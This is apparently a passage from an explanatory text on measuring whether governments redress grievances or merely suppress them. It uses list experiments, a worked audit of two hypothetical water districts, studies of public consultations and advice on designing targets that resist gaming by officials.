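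List experiments can also go wrong where people have most to fear. In Russia in 2015, people shown three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same three plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference implied 81 per cent support for Putin, close to the 86 per cent who said directly that they supported him. In 2020 and 2021 the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. Fear may not explain this gap, because Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, also found large gaps for figures whom few Russians would be afraid to discuss. Fidel Castro had 56 per cent support when interviewers asked directly and 34 per cent by the list method. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the former Soviet leader, was also 22 points lower by the list method.

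People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it. Replacing the other politicians with ordinary statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", made the problem worse. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. They recommend that every such study include a placebo list, which tests a harmless item in the same way.

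*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), a newer Chinese study with a similar weakness, compared two large national surveys in the same 74 prefectures. When interviewers asked directly in 2014, 37.8 per cent of people said they trusted county officials, but a list experiment in 2015 put the share at 23.4 per cent. In the direct answers, people who received pensions or health insurance also appeared to trust officials more, but this link disappeared in the list data. A ministry that relied on the direct answers would have concluded that its welfare programmes were increasing trust.

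The 14-point gap is no larger than some of the gaps for Castro, so undercounting could explain part or all of it. The two surveys also took place in different years, and one used a scale from 0 to 10 while the other used a count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the list answers could also have weakened the link with welfare. Their result is a good reason to distrust direct questions about officials in China, but it doesn't reliably show exactly how many people trust those officials.

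The auditor in Riverside and Hillside can get around some of this by asking about something people would want to hide, instead of about support. The statement is "I kept quiet about a problem because I was afraid of what officials might do". Undercounting lowers the estimate, so it can't create a false impression of fear. The auditor surveys 2,000 people in each district:

| | Asked directly | List experiment | 95% interval for the list |
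|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 4% | 24% | 16% to 32% |
| Hillside | 4% | 7% | 0% to 15% |

Careless answers could still raise the estimate. With three harmless statements on the list, people who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on the short list and 2 on the long one. If one person in ten does this, it adds about five points to the estimate for something nobody has done. Hillside's 7 per cent may therefore mean little. Random answers could turn a true 4 per cent into Riverside's 24 only if more than four people in ten gave them, and a placebo list should reveal carelessness on that scale.

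### Giving people the facts

The auditor next tests endorsement after full information, one of the three standards of redress, on 400 complainants in each district who have not yet taken part. Half of them say straight away whether they accept how the office dealt with their complaint. The other half first see an inspector's report on their own water, the cost of a repair and the rules for appeals. In Riverside, 70 per cent of those who answer straight away accept the outcome, compared with 30 per cent of those who see the information first. In Hillside the shares are 88 and 85 per cent.

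The facts the auditor gives residents should be about the water, not about what their neighbours think. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues found that telling Russians that Putin was less popular lowered their own support for him, in list experiments as well as in direct answers, and some of them seem to have sincerely changed their minds. If the auditor told Riverside's residents that their neighbours were unhappy, acceptance might fall even if nobody had learned anything about the pipes. Likewise, a district that advertises a 95 per cent satisfaction rate may be helping to keep it high.

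### What happened when the target began

In Riverside, recorded complaints fell from 400 to 250 in the first month of the target, and "enquiries" rose by 130. No crew could repair enough pipes in a month to cause that drop. In Hillside, complaints fell gradually over 20 months, first in the streets where the district had replaced the pipes.

A sudden break isn't proof on its own, because ministries often introduce a target together with new software or a new budget, and a better form might correctly separate questions about bills from reports of leaks. The auditor can check this by reading a sample of the 130 extra enquiries. Comparing Riverside with a district that got the new form without the target would also help. If complaints there fell by 10 per cent, the form could account for about a quarter of Riverside's 40 per cent fall, but not the rest.

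### The verdict on the two districts

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in complaints | 40% | 40% |
| Reported satisfaction | 95% | 95% |
| Closed cases with the fault remaining | 65% | 15% |
| Appeals | Up 30% | Down 35% |
| Kept quiet out of fear (list estimate) | 24% | 7% |
| Accept the outcome once informed | 30% | 85% |
| Timing of the fall | In one month | Over 20 months, following repairs |

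Complaints in Riverside fell mostly through pacification. Clerks moved complaints to another list and closed cases without repairs, and some residents were too frightened to report problems. Complaints in Hillside fell mostly through redress, at least for the people who complained.

This verdict is very unlikely to be wrong by chance, because the 50-point gap between the inspection results has an interval of about 42 to 58 points. It could still be wrong if the auditor's inspection didn't show how the crews had left the pipes. For example, Riverside's crews might have repaired 100 of the 130 faults properly before a flood broke the pipes again. Job sheets and photographs from before the flood would show whether they had.

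The auditor also needs to know what share of faults went unrepaired before the target was introduced. If old maintenance records suggest that Riverside used to leave 90 per cent unrepaired, 65 per cent is an improvement. The district would deserve credit for it, although most of the fall in complaints would still come from the clerks' relabelling.

Hillside's result depends on the homes that never complained. If 90 of 200 such homes turned out to have bad water, the district would have been repairing pipes for people who know how to complain and neglecting everyone else. Complaints would have fallen because of real repairs, but many grievances would remain.

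### Three hard cases

An engineer from outside the district confirms that ten of the 30 Hillside homes that still have a fault stand on ground too unstable for new pipes, so their faults can't be fixed. The district sends these homes a water tanker every day and has halved their bills. If the tanker does come and the households can challenge the amount, the auditor could count this as compensation, which would reduce the share without redress from 15 to 10 per cent. The auditor should report these cases separately, because an office that doesn't want to spend money could call a fault impossible to fix when it isn't.

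Some losses can't be compensated. If contaminated water has killed a child, the district can admit fault, pay the family and replace the pipe, and the parents may still write to the mayor every month for years. Their letters aren't evidence that the district has failed to act since the death, but a complaint target that counted them would give the district a reason to silence the family.

**Repairs can raise complaints.** A third district has 1,000 bad connections and repairs 500 of them. Residents see that complaining works, and the share of those with bad water who complain each month rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Complaints go up from 100 to 150, although half as many people have bad water. The auditor should ask when each fault began and whether the person has complained before. Many first complaints about old faults would suggest that people have started to expect an answer. The auditor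 would still need to inspect randomly chosen homes, because officials in a district where the water was getting worse could also attribute the rise in complaints to growing trust.

**A consultation that changes nothing.** *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how three governments consulted the public about AI policy. Colombia accepted comments for about a week and received 73 responses. Six days after comments closed, it published a final plan with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and used them to refine the plan. An American agency received 326 comments and mentioned them in its report without showing what they had changed. Australia received 510 submissions and held roundtables and a virtual town hall. More than five months later, it published a response that linked some concerns to measures,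 including a temporary group of expert advisers.

Aaronson and Moreno rate none of the three as responsive, because none really changed its policies in response to the comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia, which at least explained what it had done with some of them, though it might have appointed the advisers anyway. Six days was long enough for Colombia to read 73 responses, so the speed proves little. The unchanged text is better evidence, though it could also mean that most people liked the draft.

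A stricter test has to start before the consultation opens. Officials give the auditor a sealed statement of what they would decide if nobody commented. Afterwards the auditor compares it with the final decision, traces each difference to a comment, and checks whether officials gave reasons for rejecting the most common proposals. Officials could game this by putting a bad clause in the statement so that they can remove it later and appear responsive. The auditor should therefore give more weight to changes that require the government to spend money or give up power.

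### Setting a better target

The ministry can use what it has learned to change the target, but an optimizer will look for ways around the new one too.

A government should first take the measuring away from the people it is judging. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors reported more truthfully and that the factories then polluted less. Officials in Riverside could still bribe an outside inspector or press residents to say that their water is fine. A bonus for accuracy can also fail because it rewards an inspector for agreeing with the rechecker, and the two could share their notes.

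Scoring causes instead of tickets would stop an office from earning twelve good marks for patching the same pipe twelve times. The ministry could count the places where a fault returns within a year, so that an office scores better by replacing the pipe. A clerk might then log the second burst at the neighbouring address to hide the repeat. The ministry can make that harder by grouping reports by stretch of pipe, using a map that the district can't edit. Even an honest office might neglect serious faults that happen only once, so those need a separate score.

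Managers shouldn't lose money because residents report more problems. Otherwise a manager who makes complaining easier will be penalized, as the third district's manager would be. But if extra complaints carry no penalty, a bad manager can explain away any increase as a sign of trust. And if the score still includes the share of complaints resolved, the office can raise it by inviting trivial complaints and resolving those. The ministry therefore has to keep judging managers on the state of the water.

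The government should also base no rewards on the results of some checks, such as the tests in randomly chosen homes, and should change these checks from year to year. If software handles the complaints, its developer has to keep the results out of its training too. Managers will try to learn which homes are on the list, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's doubts about secrecy apply here, because insiders tend to find out first. Drawing the addresses on the morning of the visit would give managers less time to learn them.

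The ministry will also be tempted to attach bonuses to these checks once they prove reliable, and would then need new checks. But if nothing depends on the results, officials may ignore them, as they did with Indore's water complaints. The ministry could avoid this by announcing that a bad result will lead to a full inspection and money for repairs, and that it will consider penalties only after several rounds of checks give the same result.
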